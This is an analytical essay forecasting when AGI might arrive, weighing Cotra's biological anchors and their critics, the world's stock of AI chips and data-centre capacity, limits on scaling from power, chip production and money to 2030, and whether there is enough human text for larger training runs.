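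By early 2026 she was mainly extrapolating from the length of the tasks that models can complete. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), she gave about a 10% chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of the year. That forecast doesn't depend on how much computation a brain does.

### Training runs larger than a lifetime

Developers have now far exceeded the plain lifetime figure of 10²⁴ FLOP. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, and Google's 2022 language model PaLM took 2.5 × 10²⁴. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶, or 500 lifetimes, the largest estimate it had published for any model. Developers rarely disclose these figures, and there have probably been larger runs since. If the largest runs kept growing fourfold a year after Grok 4, they reached about 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP by mid-2026, twice Cotra's estimate before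 she ruled out the low values.

No system has yet met the Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI, which requires outperforming top professionals in every non-physical occupation. So either the lifetime anchor is too low, or current methods get less out of each FLOP than the brain does.

The anchor would be too low if the brain does more computation than Carlsmith's range allows. To match Grok 4's total over a lifetime, the brain would have to do about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, which is five times the top of that range but well within what he considered possible. The anchor also leaves out whatever evolution contributed. Unlike an untrained network, a baby's brain doesn't start with random connections, and the genome may provide a structure that a developer would have to use computation to find.

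There is better evidence that current methods are less efficient than the brain. Somebody who read three or four words a second, day and night, for 30 years would read about 3.5 billion words. Qwen3-8B, a fairly small model, was trained on 36 trillion tokens, equivalent to nearly 8,000 times as many words. Some of that extra training taught the model more languages and obscure facts than any person could learn, but it still makes mistakes on work that a person learns from a handful of examples.

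Known methods have not produced AGI with 500 lifetimes of computation, which suggests that their inefficiency factor is above 500, if Carlsmith's estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is about right. This doesn't set an upper limit on the factor. Somewhat larger training runs could produce AGI if the factor is 10,000, but not if it is 10⁹. If known methods can't learn some necessary ability, no amount of computation would be enough.

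The other anchors are harder to compare with actual training runs because they are based on 2020 methods. If algorithmic efficiency has tripled every year since then, Grok 4's training run was equivalent to about 10²⁹ FLOP using 2020 methods. That is above Cotra's lifetime median but about 1,000 times below her next anchor. If efficiency has improved more slowly, the gap is wider. So no training run has yet tested the larger anchors.

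### Does the brain constrain AI?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It*, rejected the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), arguing that AI will use computation so differently from a brain or evolution that the amounts they used are no guide to how much AI will need. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody concludes that AGI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. He also expected a change of method that could not be modelled as a steady rate of algorithmic progress. Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) illustrates this with aeroplanes, which nobody could build in 1900 and several countries could build in 1920.

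An odd result in Cotra's framework supports Yudkowsky. In 2022 DeepMind found that developers had been making their models too large and training them on too little data. This finding let developers train better models with the same amount of computation, so it should have brought AGI closer. In Cotra's framework it pushed AGI further away, because she had based the model's size on the brain, and a model of that size now needed more data. Some readers of her 2022 update took this as a sign that her estimate relied too heavily on the brain.

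Cotra answers that the framework gives a soft upper bound, because training one enormous model with the methods of 2020 is an unusually brute-force way to reach transformative AI. If researchers find a better way, it will come sooner. Holden Karnofsky, who then co-led Open Philanthropy, replied similarly to Yudkowsky. He valued the anchors mainly for putting loose limits on the date and never claimed that they could pinpoint it.

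This is a good defence of the report as a forecast, but it doesn't help much in judging known methods. An upper bound on the date can hold because somebody invents a better method, and the scenario excludes new methods. The anchors can serve as a bound for known methods only if those methods would work at some affordable scale, which critics such as Yudkowsky dispute.

Cotra's forecast was too late if AGI arrives when most forecasters now expect it. Alexander blames her assumed growth rates more than her anchors. She assumed that effective compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold a year according to later data from Epoch AI. Most of the difference came from algorithms, which improved by about 200% a year instead of the 30% she assumed. With the newer figures, an updated version of her model gives 2030 as the date for AGI. Alexander adds that the most plausible anchor,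 a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days, is close to the average of all the anchors, so dropping the others would hardly change the result.

The corrected model's date of 2030 can't be checked yet, and its agreement with other current forecasts is only weak evidence that the anchors are right. Alexander also confuses two quantities in ruling out the shortest training horizon on the grounds that systems that can do tasks lasting seconds are plainly not AGI. METR measures how long a task a finished model can complete, while Cotra's horizon is how much experience each training example needs. Pretraining gives feedback on every token, and models built on it now complete software tasks that take people many hours, so the short-horizon anchor looks more plausible than it did in 2020.

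Forecasts can also be sensitive to their assumptions. A commenter on *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* recalls writing a report in which different reasonable assumptions changed the answer by more than a factor of 1,000.

### Estimates from prediction error and trends

Epoch AI's *Direct Approach* (2023) uses scaling laws, rather than comparisons with the brain, to estimate how much computation a model would need for its writing to be indistinguishable from a person's over the length of, say, a scientific paper. A model that could reliably write at that level could presumably do much of a scientist's intellectual work.

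The calculation relies on the part of a model's prediction error that more training could remove. This excess error measures how much evidence each token gives a perfect judge that a machine wrote the text. If it is 0.1 bits per token, the judge has about 7 bits of evidence after 70 tokens, which amounts to odds of more than 100 to 1. To avoid detection for 7,000 tokens, roughly the length of a paper, the model would have to cut its excess error a hundredfold. Under DeepMind's 2022 scaling law, ten times the computation reduces the excess error by only about 30%, so a hundredfold cut takes about 10¹³ times the computation.

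Real judges are less perceptive than a perfect judge. If a human expert needs ten times as much text to spot the machine, a tenfold cut is enough, and the extra computation falls from a factor of 10¹³ to about three million. The answer therefore depends heavily on how much more text a human expert needs, which is hard to measure.

The weakest part of the method is inferring ability from prediction error. A model may be able to do a scientist's work even if anybody can recognise its writing as a machine's, so it might need far less computation than the calculation suggests. Epoch AI therefore treats the result as an upper bound. However, the estimate could also be too low. Papers leave out most of the failed experiments and changes of plan behind the finished work, so a model could learn to write convincing papers without learning to produce the results in them. One wrong decision in the middle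 of a project can also ruin it while adding almost nothing to the average prediction error. Finally, the method does not account for reinforcement learning, which improves what a model can do without aiming to make its text more like a person's.

Other forecasters extrapolate the effects of AI on research rather than using prediction error. Kwa (2026), in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, took current growth in computation and algorithmic progress as given and estimated a median date of late 2032 for AI to automate more than 99% of AI research and development. A model like this can include whatever has made recent systems better, even if nobody understands it, but it doesn't show whether further progress needs something that recent progress didn't.

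### A trillion times more computation

People who doubt that AGI is near often don't say whether they think developers lack computation or the right method. In *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* (2021), Daniel Kokotajlo separates these doubts by asking what researchers could build with the ideas of 2020 if they had a trillion times as much computation (12 orders of magnitude, or OOMs). His examples include a vastly larger language model, a game-playing agent trained on a huge range of games, and a simulation of evolution.

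A trillion times GPT-3's training compute is about 3 × 10³⁵ FLOP. Cotra's anchors with medians below that figure carry 60% of her weight, so anyone who accepts her weights should consider this amount more likely than not to be enough. Anyone who still expects failure must doubt the method or the data. Byrnes, for example, thinks we already have the chips but lack the method.

A "yes" can be misleading, though, because researchers with so much computation might discover a new learning method by searching blindly through millions of network designs or letting simulated creatures evolve. Their success would then not show that known methods are enough. The fairest version of the question limits researchers to scaling up what they already know how to build.

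The same question can be asked about smaller increases, and developers have begun to answer it. Grok 4 took about 1,600 times as much computation to train as GPT-3, a little over three orders of magnitude, and was not AGI. Five more years of fourfold annual growth would bring the largest runs to nearly seven orders of magnitude above GPT-3. If someone thinks twelve orders would be enough but seven would not, their doubt is about computation, and more efficient training could remove it. Someone who expects known methods to fail even at twelve has little reason to change their mind when a company builds a larger data centre.

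## What existing chips can supply and how far better methods stretch them

If known methods could produce AGI with enough computation, we need to know how much computation is available. The largest training run with a published estimate is still Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A company that used the biggest data centre of autumn 2026 entirely for one run could get about 9 times as much in three months, or nearly 40 times as much in a year. If AGI needed far more than that, several companies would have to pool their chips, factories would have to make more, or researchers would have to find methods that need less computation.

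### The stock of chips

Analysts measure the world's stock of AI chips in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that would have the same capacity. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a public database, compares chips by their peak speed at 8-bit precision, so a Google TPUv7 counts as about 2.3 H100s.

According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), chip designers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. If data centres take three months to install chips, about 16 million of these were running by then. If they take six months, about 12 million were.

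In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that the capacity sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. Designers sold about 4 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025. If sales then grew at the same rate, cumulative sales reached about 40 million by the end of September 2026, with some 30 million installed. These totals are rough, because Epoch AI's estimates for individual chips could typically be off by half in either direction and the database doesn't subtract retired chips.

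Growth was faster in 2023, when ChatGPT set off a rush to buy H100 chips and quarterly sales grew about sixfold. Epoch AI sees some evidence of a further slowdown since 2024, but it isn't statistically significant. Any slowdown may only reflect a lull between chip generations, because Nvidia had recorded no sales of the new Rubin chips in the quarter that ended in July.

The largest single site is Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, which belongs to SpaceXAI, formerly xAI. In late November 2026 Epoch AI put it at 1.475 million H100-equivalents, ahead of OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, with just over a million. Colossus 1, the largest site in September 2024, had 100,000. In June 2026 Epoch AI calculated that the largest site's capacity had been doubling every seven months. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) had found that the leading systems doubled every nine months from 2019 to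 2025, so construction of the largest sites seems to have sped up.

The companies that train the best models use less than half of all AI chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives median estimates for the end of 2025: about 1.7 million H100-equivalents for OpenAI, 1.6 million for Google DeepMind, 1.2 million for Anthropic, 1 million for Meta's frontier laboratory and 0.6 million for SpaceXAI. These estimates are very uncertain, and DeepMind's figure could be anywhere from 1 million to 2.5 million. Together the five used just under two fifths of the 16 million H100-equivalents then running. Epoch AI thinks the rest probably went to smaller developers, companies running open models and other kinds of AI, such as systems that choose what appears in social media feeds.

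### What a million chips can do in 90 days

The training compute that a cluster can supply is the number of chips × the FLOP/s of each chip × utilisation × the length of the run in seconds. Utilisation is the share of their peak rate that the chips achieve in practice. They lose the rest while they wait for data, for one another or for repairs, and 40% is a reasonable figure for a large pretraining run. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so a million H100-equivalents would supply

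10⁶ × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP,

or six times the estimate for Grok 4. The result is proportional to every factor, so twice the chips or twice the time gives twice the computation. Training at 8-bit precision instead of 16-bit would also double it, because an H100 performs about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at 8 bits.

| Chips used for one run | H100-equivalents | FLOP in 90 days | FLOP in a year |
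|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of OpenAI's research chips, end of 2025 | 220,000 | 7 × 10²⁶ | 3 × 10²⁷ |
| The example above | 1 million | 3 × 10²⁷ | 1.3 × 10²⁸ |
| All of Colossus 2, November 2026 | 1.475 million | 5 × 10²⁷ | 1.9 × 10²⁸ |
| All of Google's installed chips, end of 2025 | 4 million | 1.2 × 10²⁸ | 5 × 10²⁸ |
| All AI chips installed worldwide, autumn 2026 | 30 million | 9 × 10²⁸ | 4 × 10²⁹ |

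The small share in the OpenAI row is realistic. In 2025 OpenAI split its capacity about evenly between serving users and research, according to Epoch AI. In 2024 most of its research capacity went to experiments rather than final training runs, and other laboratories do the same. If a quarter of the research chips went to one final run, a company with 1.7 million H100-equivalents would train a model with about as much compute as Grok 4. So published runs are much smaller than the hardware would allow mainly because developers use their chips for other work.

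Inference is the most expensive of these uses to cut, because a developer that takes chips away from customers gives up the revenue that pays for its next data centre. Competition for chips also grew in 2026. Hourly rental prices rose about 30%, and demand for tokens seems to be growing much faster than the capacity to generate them, according to a May finding on Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page.

In reinforcement learning, utilisation can fall well below 40%, because the model spends much of its training generating attempts one token at a time, which leaves chips idle more often while data arrives from memory. Newer chips reduce this problem. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, using an index that also covers memory and communication between chips, while raw 8-bit computation had grown 2.6-fold. Since generating attempts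 is the same kind of work as running an agent, counting only FLOP may understate how much the world's stock of chips has improved for this kind of training.

### If factories made no more chips

Under the strict reading, a developer has the chips of autumn 2026 and at most a year to use them. It could still go well beyond Grok 4 by no longer serving customers, postponing experiments and training for the full year. If it was still training at 16-bit precision, it could also switch to 8-bit, although the largest developers have probably already done so.

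The size of a developer's largest training run would depend on how many chips it controlled. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. Google alone owned about a quarter. It could have reached 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, or 10²⁹ at 8-bit precision, by using all its chips for a single year-long run. But it would have had to close its cloud business to AI customers and turn off the systems that choose its advertisements, and it would be very unlikely to do that for an experiment that might fail.

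All the chips in the world would supply about 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP in a year, or twice that at 8-bit precision. No company or government could assemble them, since they belong to rivals in different countries, and nobody has shown that so many scattered chips can train one model together. A more realistic ceiling for the strict reading is therefore between 10²⁸ and 10²⁹ FLOP. That is near or somewhat above the median of Cotra's lifetime anchor and at least 1,000 times below her next anchor, though she based both on the less efficient methods of 2020.

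A developer could also adopt every useful published method it has not yet tried. The gain is hard to estimate but probably modest, because the leading laboratories already follow one another's work closely. Methods discovered later fall outside the strict reading of the question, but they would matter a great deal if chip production stopped and research continued.

### How fast methods improve

Estimates of algorithmic progress range from threefold to 60-fold a year, largely because they measure different things.

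The threefold figure, from Ho and colleagues' 2024 study, covers only pretraining, not reinforcement learning, which hardly affects prediction error but makes models much better at mathematics and programming. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by Ho and another group of colleagues, puts the results of many benchmarks on one scale and compares models of equal ability. It estimates that the computation needed to reach a given ability fell about sixfold a year, with wide uncertainty. An estimate based on benchmarks should be higher than the threefold one, because benchmark scores also improve with better data and reinforcement learning.

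In December 2025 a team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, estimated that catch-up progress was much faster still, at 16- to 60-fold a year. Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed to match an ability after some model has already reached it. Developers who are catching up know that the goal is possible and roughly how the leader got there. They can train a small model on the answers of a larger one, a technique called distillation, without counting the larger model's training compute in the small model's total. They can also tune the small model for the benchmarks that people will use to compare it with others.

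The first developer to train AGI would have no AGI to copy from and no test results showing which approach works. So the MIRI team's figure is a better guide to how quickly others could follow the first AGI than to how quickly known methods could reach it. An estimate of this sort also depends heavily on the ability chosen. For example, Epoch AI finds that the cost of running a language model at a fixed level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level.

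Small differences in the yearly rate of efficiency gains compound quickly. A hundredfold gain, somewhat more than the increase in training compute from GPT-3 to GPT-4, would take 4.2 years at threefold a year and 2.6 years at sixfold. At the rates for catch-up progress, it would take 13 to 20 months. After a hundredfold gain, the 90-day run on a million H100-equivalents would be equivalent to using 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP with 2026 methods, about as much compute as most of the world's present chips could supply in a year.

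### Whether methods would keep improving without new chips

All these rates come from years when computation was growing very fast. For two reasons, they might not hold on a fixed stock of chips.

Some improvements help only in large training runs. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues traced most of the measured progress to the switch from LSTMs to transformers and found that the transformer's advantage grew with the amount of computation.

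A method of this kind stops yielding further gains when training runs stop growing. Some of the progress that forecasters attribute to better methods may therefore come from more hardware, and that part would stop if chip production stopped. However, this finding depends heavily on one transition. Gundlach and colleagues saw little change with scale in many of the other innovations they tested, and those would help as much with a fixed stock of chips as with a growing one.

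The other reason is that researchers need computation to find out what works. OpenAI's total computing capacity grew about 17-fold in the two years to the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate, and much of it went to experiments. Nobody knows how much progress OpenAI would have made with only the chips it had in 2023.

The shortage would be worst for large experiments. A million H100-equivalents can complete about 150 training runs the size of GPT-4's (around 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP) in 90 days, but only six the size of Grok 4's. A laboratory could still test hundreds of small changes. But if an improvement showed up only at the scale of Grok 4, researchers would get only a few attempts each quarter, and each would take chips away from customers or the next model.

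On the other hand, researchers with a fixed supply of chips would have a stronger reason to look for more efficient methods, and AI systems may speed up their work. Still, assuming a threefold gain each year looks more optimistic than cautious for a world that has stopped making chips. A prudent estimate would allow well over four years for a hundredfold gain.

### Limits on growth to 2030

Under the trend reading, factories keep making chips and companies keep building data centres. In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), Epoch AI estimated the largest training run that would be technically feasible by the end of the decade under each of several constraints.

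| Constraint | Largest feasible run by 2030 (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Electricity at one campus | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Electricity across linked US sites | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chip production | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency within a run | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

It concluded that training runs of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be possible. That is 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4 and 400 times that used for Grok 4. It projected that electricity would run short first, followed by chips.

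#### Electricity and construction

Epoch AI based its estimate of the power needed on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Training it took 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP on 16,000 H100s, which needed 27 MW with cooling and other equipment. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP is 5,000 times larger. But Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient by 2030, 8-bit training to double efficiency again and runs to last three times as long. Together these cut the power needed by a factor of 24, so the run would need about 200 times as much as Llama 3.1, or roughly 6 GW. The United States produced 477 GW on average in 2023.

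Companies have since added power faster than Epoch AI assumed. In 2024 it projected that North American AI data centres would grow from 3 GW at the end of 2023 to about 30 GW in 2030. By November 2026 the 99 large sites that Epoch AI tracks, most of them in the United States, totalled 20 GW.

Planned individual sites are smaller than the 5 GW campus that the 2024 projections allowed for by 2030. The largest in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) is Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin, which should have about 2.3 GW for its computing equipment when it is complete in 2028. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion to have the most computing capacity in January 2028, equivalent to 3.7 million H100 chips. If Hyperion opens on time, the record for a single site will have risen 2.5-fold in 14 months, which is slower than the recent doubling every seven months.

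At 8-bit precision and 40% utilisation, a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP lasting 300 days would need nearly 10 million H100-equivalents. Colossus 2 uses about 845 watts per H100-equivalent, so a cluster of that size would need about 8 GW with present chips. If energy efficiency kept improving at its past rate of 28% a year, a cluster with the same computing power would need about 4 GW three years later. None of the sites Epoch AI tracks is due to reach that size by 2028. Unless somebody built a larger campus, the developer would have to link two or three of them. Epoch AI thought this feasible in 2024 and believed Google had already trained Gemini Ultra across several data centres. It expected connecting the sites to be less of a problem than finding the electricity.

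Construction times make 2029 and 2030 harder to predict than 2027. A company can arrange new gas or solar power within three to five years, and the most recent American power stations above 3 GW took about five years to build. A developer that wants several more gigawatts by 2030 therefore has to commit by about 2027, before it knows how well the models of 2028 will sell.

#### Chip production

An AI chip needs a processor, stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and advanced packaging, which joins the two closely enough for data to move quickly between them. In March 2026 Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that packaging and HBM had been the bottlenecks in 2025, while factories could have supplied more processors. Manufacturers can expand packaging and HBM production without new science, but new production lines take time to build.

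If they succeed, the next limit is likely to be the factories that make the processors. The most advanced factories rely on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on a chip and are made only by ASML, a Dutch company. So far, designers have obtained more AI processors by taking factory capacity that would otherwise have made chips for phones and laptops, but that source will eventually run out. If AI processors took up a tenth of the most advanced capacity and their share doubled each year, they would use all of it in little more than three years. From then on, output could grow only as fast as ASML delivers machines and chipmakers build factories around them.

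None of this rules out a single run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Such a run needs 10 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of what the industry had sold by September 2026. OpenAI had 1.7 million at the end of 2025, and another fourfold increase in 2026 would give it about 7 million. Chip production matters more for how often developers could repeat such a run and how many customers they could serve at the same time.

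#### Latency

Adding chips doesn't always make a training run faster. At each training step, the network processes a batch of tokens layer by layer, works backwards through the layers to calculate how its parameters should change, and then updates them. More chips can handle a larger batch at once, but they can't start a layer before the previous one has finished. A run of five million steps can finish in 90 days only if each step averages less than 1.6 seconds, however many chips the developer owns.

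Developers can reduce the number of steps by making each batch larger. Beyond a certain size, called the critical batch size, adding tokens to a batch helps less and less, so larger models need more steps. Larger models also tend to have more layers, which makes each step longer. Epoch AI estimated that these delays limit a training run to between 3 × 10³⁰ and 10³² FLOP, at least 15 times the run it considered feasible by 2030.

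That estimate predates the growth of reinforcement learning, where the delays can be much longer. If one attempt at a difficult task takes two hours and the developer waits for each round of attempts to finish before updating the model, a 90-day run has time for about 1,000 updates. Developers can overlap the rounds, letting slow attempts continue while the model learns from quick ones, but some of the attempts it learns from then come from an older version of the model. If AGI requires practice on tasks that last for days, latency may become a problem well below 10³⁰ FLOP.

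### Money and the expected slowdown

Money is now a more pressing limit than any technical one. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training a frontier model has risen 3.5-fold a year since 2020. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computation and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Across the industry, capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output.

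The largest cloud companies paid for most of the early growth out of their own earnings. In June 2026 Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page reported that combined capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. Further growth would then depend on lenders and outside investors, who are still willing to fund it. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that the chip company Broadcom has joined the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone to provide more than 20 GW of computing infrastructure for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2028. The first $35 billion is for 1 GW. At that rate, the whole plan would cost about $700 billion.

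Leading developers have been able to expand their computing capacity faster than the industry because they started with a small share of the total. Epoch AI illustrates how soon this could end with an example in which OpenAI and Anthropic together have 20% of the world's AI computing capacity and quadruple it each year, while the total triples. Their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five. Epoch AI's later data show the total growing only 2.6-fold in the year to November 2026. If that rate continued and the two companies still quadrupled their capacity each year, they would reach 80% in a little over three years, or by early 2029 counting from the end of 2025.

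After that, the leaders could keep quadrupling their capacity only if the whole industry did. Chips become only about 30% more cost-effective each year, so Epoch AI calculates that worldwide spending would have to more than double annually. If it started from $1 trillion in 2027, it would pass $8 trillion in 2030, around 7% of current world output. Epoch AI considers this possible only if AI has begun to speed up the whole economy dramatically by then.

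Epoch AI says, on a page updated in November 2026, that the trends in training compute, cost and power appear set to continue through 2030. That is compatible with the argument about spending up to about 2028, because the sites for that period are already under construction. For the last two years of the decade, the argument about spending is stronger, because extending a trend doesn't show who would pay, and by then the leaders will have little of other companies' capacity left to take over.

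The stock of chips would keep growing even if spending stopped rising, because companies would still buy better chips with the same money. If the stock had been growing 2.6-fold a year, it would grow by about 80% in the first year after spending levelled off and 40% in the fourth. A developer could also make its biggest training run grow faster than its total stock for a while by giving that run a larger share of its capacity.

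Growth in training compute has been ahead of the path that Epoch AI set out in 2024. From Llama 3.1 in mid-2024, fourfold growth would have led to about 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP a year later, and Grok 4 took three times as much. No developer has since disclosed a larger run, so it is uncertain how far ahead the industry remains. Starting from Grok 4 in July 2025, different growth rates give these dates for a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP:

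| Growth of the largest training run | Date of a 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP run |
|---|---|
| Fivefold a year, as since 2020 | Spring 2029 |
| Fourfold a year | Late 2029 |
| Threefold a year | End of 2030 |
| 2.5-fold a year | Early 2032 |
| Fourfold until 2028, then 1.5-fold | Spring 2034 |

The last case roughly matches what would happen if spending stopped rising at the start of 2028. The largest run would then reach about 7 × 10²⁸ FLOP by autumn 2031, the end of the five years that the trend reading allows. That is 140 times the computation used to train Grok 4, but a third of what Epoch AI expected to be feasible by 2030. If AGI needs ten times Grok 4's computation, the slowdown would come too late to prevent it. If it needs a thousand times as much, developers would need better methods to make up most of the difference.

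## Whether there is enough data

A larger training run needs more data as well as more chips. By a common rule of thumb, the run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP that Epoch AI thought feasible by 2030 would need about 820 trillion tokens, while the public web holds perhaps 60 to 100 trillion different tokens worth training on. Developers can cover part of the gap by repeating text. They can also train models on tasks whose results a program can check, which produces new data during training. This second method works well for mathematics and code, but less reliably elsewhere.

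### The stock of human text

*Will we run out of data?* (2024), by Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, gives the best-known estimate of how much text there is. It starts with the indexed web, the pages that search engines list. Google's index holds about 250 billion pages, an average page has 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about four bytes. Allowing for the uncertainty in each number, the paper estimates a median of 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% interval of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

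Much of this text is too low in quality to be useful. Other researchers had trained better models by filtering web text heavily, and from their results Villalobos and colleagues judged that 10% to 40% of deduplicated web text was usable. They multiplied the usable amount by three to five, because developers can train on the same text more than once, and got an effective stock of about 300 trillion tokens. Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?*, a summary of the paper, gives a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

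The figure of 300 trillion tokens therefore already includes repeated use, so multiplying it by four for repetition would count the same gain twice. Dividing it by three to five to remove the repetition leaves 60 to 100 trillion different tokens. The calculations below use 80 trillion.

How much text is usable depends on how selective the developer is. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that there are about 10 trillion tokens of high-quality public text. Epoch AI had a similar figure in 2022, but raised it after researchers found that carefully filtered web pages could train better models than collections of books and papers. One popular filtered dataset, DCLM-Baseline, keeps about 7 trillion tokens, or 2.4% of a crawl of 280 trillion. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (Jha, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that small models turned out better after one pass through unfiltered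 text than after 32 passes through this kind of filtered text. So mediocre text becomes worth using once a developer has enough computation to exhaust the good text.

Villalobos and colleagues also estimate that social media and messaging apps each hold around a quadrillion tokens of private text. Using all of it would delay a shortage by only about a year and a half, and no developer could do so. Rival companies own the platforms, much of the text is low quality, and training on people's private messages would violate their privacy and probably lead to lawsuits.

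### How many tokens a run needs

Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so a developer can spend it on more parameters (N) or more tokens (D). DeepMind trained over 400 models to find the best balance. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) concluded that developers should increase both in equal proportion. To test this, DeepMind trained Chinchilla with the same compute as its earlier model Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and four times the data. Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tasks.

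Chinchilla had 20 tokens for each parameter, and this ratio became the usual rule. If D = 20 × N, then training compute C is 6 × D² / 20, which gives

D = √(20 × C / 6).

A training run the size of Grok 4's (5 × 10²⁶ FLOP) needs about 41 trillion tokens, and a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP needs about 820 trillion. The larger run uses 400 times as much compute but only 20 times as many tokens, because its model is also 20 times larger.

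The best ratio of training tokens to parameters varies with the data and the network. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, cites evidence that a lower ratio is best for higher-quality data. But Meta found 40 tokens per parameter best for Llama 3.1 405B, according to *Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post from 2025.

Sparse models need still more tokens. In a sparse model, or mixture of experts, each layer contains many alternative blocks, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. The model can therefore store more without doing more computation per token. According to the forum post, a model that uses an eighth of its experts at a time needs about three times as many tokens per active parameter as a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token. A model that uses a thirty-second of its experts needs about six times as many. Applied to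 Meta's figure of 40 tokens per parameter, these multipliers give about 120 and 240. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) similarly finds that, for a fixed amount of compute, sparser models should have fewer active parameters, so that more of the compute can go to training on more tokens.

| Training run (FLOP) | Dense model, 20 tokens per parameter | Sparse model, 120 | Very sparse model, 240 |
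|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10²⁶ (Grok 4) | 41 trillion | 100 trillion | 140 trillion |
| 3 × 10²⁷ (a million H100s for 90 days) | 100 trillion | 240 trillion | 350 trillion |
| 10²⁸ | 180 trillion | 450 trillion | 630 trillion |
| 5 × 10²⁸ | 410 trillion | 1,000 trillion | 1,400 trillion |
| 2 × 10²⁹ | 820 trillion | 2,000 trillion | 2,800 trillion |

These figures assume that the whole run is pretraining. If half the compute goes to reinforcement learning, the run needs about 30% less text. But many developers train a smaller model on far more text than the rule specifies, because a smaller model is cheaper to run afterwards. Qwen3-8B, for example, was trained on 4,500 tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the rule minimises error only for a fixed training budget and leaves out the cost of using the model.

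Villalobos and colleagues estimated when the shortage would begin by combining the past growth of datasets, about 2.4-fold a year, with a projection of training compute. They gave an 80% chance that a single training run would first use the whole effective stock between 2026 and 2032, with a median of 2028. At 20 tokens per parameter, that run would take about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. If developers used five times as many tokens per parameter, they would reach the limit a year earlier, at about 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Later models could still train on the same text, but larger runs would have little new text to add.

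The median still looks reasonable. If the compute used in the largest training run has grown fourfold a year since Grok 4 and continues to do so, it will reach 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in late 2028.

### What repeated text is worth

The allowance for repetition rests on Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, who trained about 400 models with up to 9 billion parameters. They found that up to four passes through the same text were almost as good as fresh text. For example, a model that went through 44 billion tokens four times ended with a loss only 0.5% higher than one trained on 178 billion different tokens. Returns faded after that, and beyond about 16 passes they fell off very quickly. The team summed this up in a formula, where U is the number of different tokens and R is the number of passes after the first:

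effective tokens = U × [1 + 15 × (1 − e^(−R/15))]

Under the formula, four passes over 80 trillion different tokens are equivalent to about 300 trillion fresh ones. The run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP needs 820 trillion tokens, or just over ten passes, which would be equivalent to about 630 trillion fresh tokens, a fairly mild shortage.

Later experiments suggest that the shortage would be worse. In the formula, extra passes can become useless but never harmful. In practice a model can overfit, meaning it memorises its training text and gets worse at predicting other text. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha et al., 2025) reports that this happened after enough passes, and notes that Muennighoff's team left out most of its overfitted runs when fitting the formula.

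Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, compared each training run on repeated text with a single pass through the same text and with an equally long run on fresh text. A token in the second pass was worth 87% to 102% of a fresh one. At around 20 tokens per parameter, the average value of a repeated token had fallen to half that of a fresh one by four or five passes. With a fixed stock of text, a developer with more compute should train a larger model for more passes, but only up to five or six. They predict that more compute beyond that point makes the model worse.

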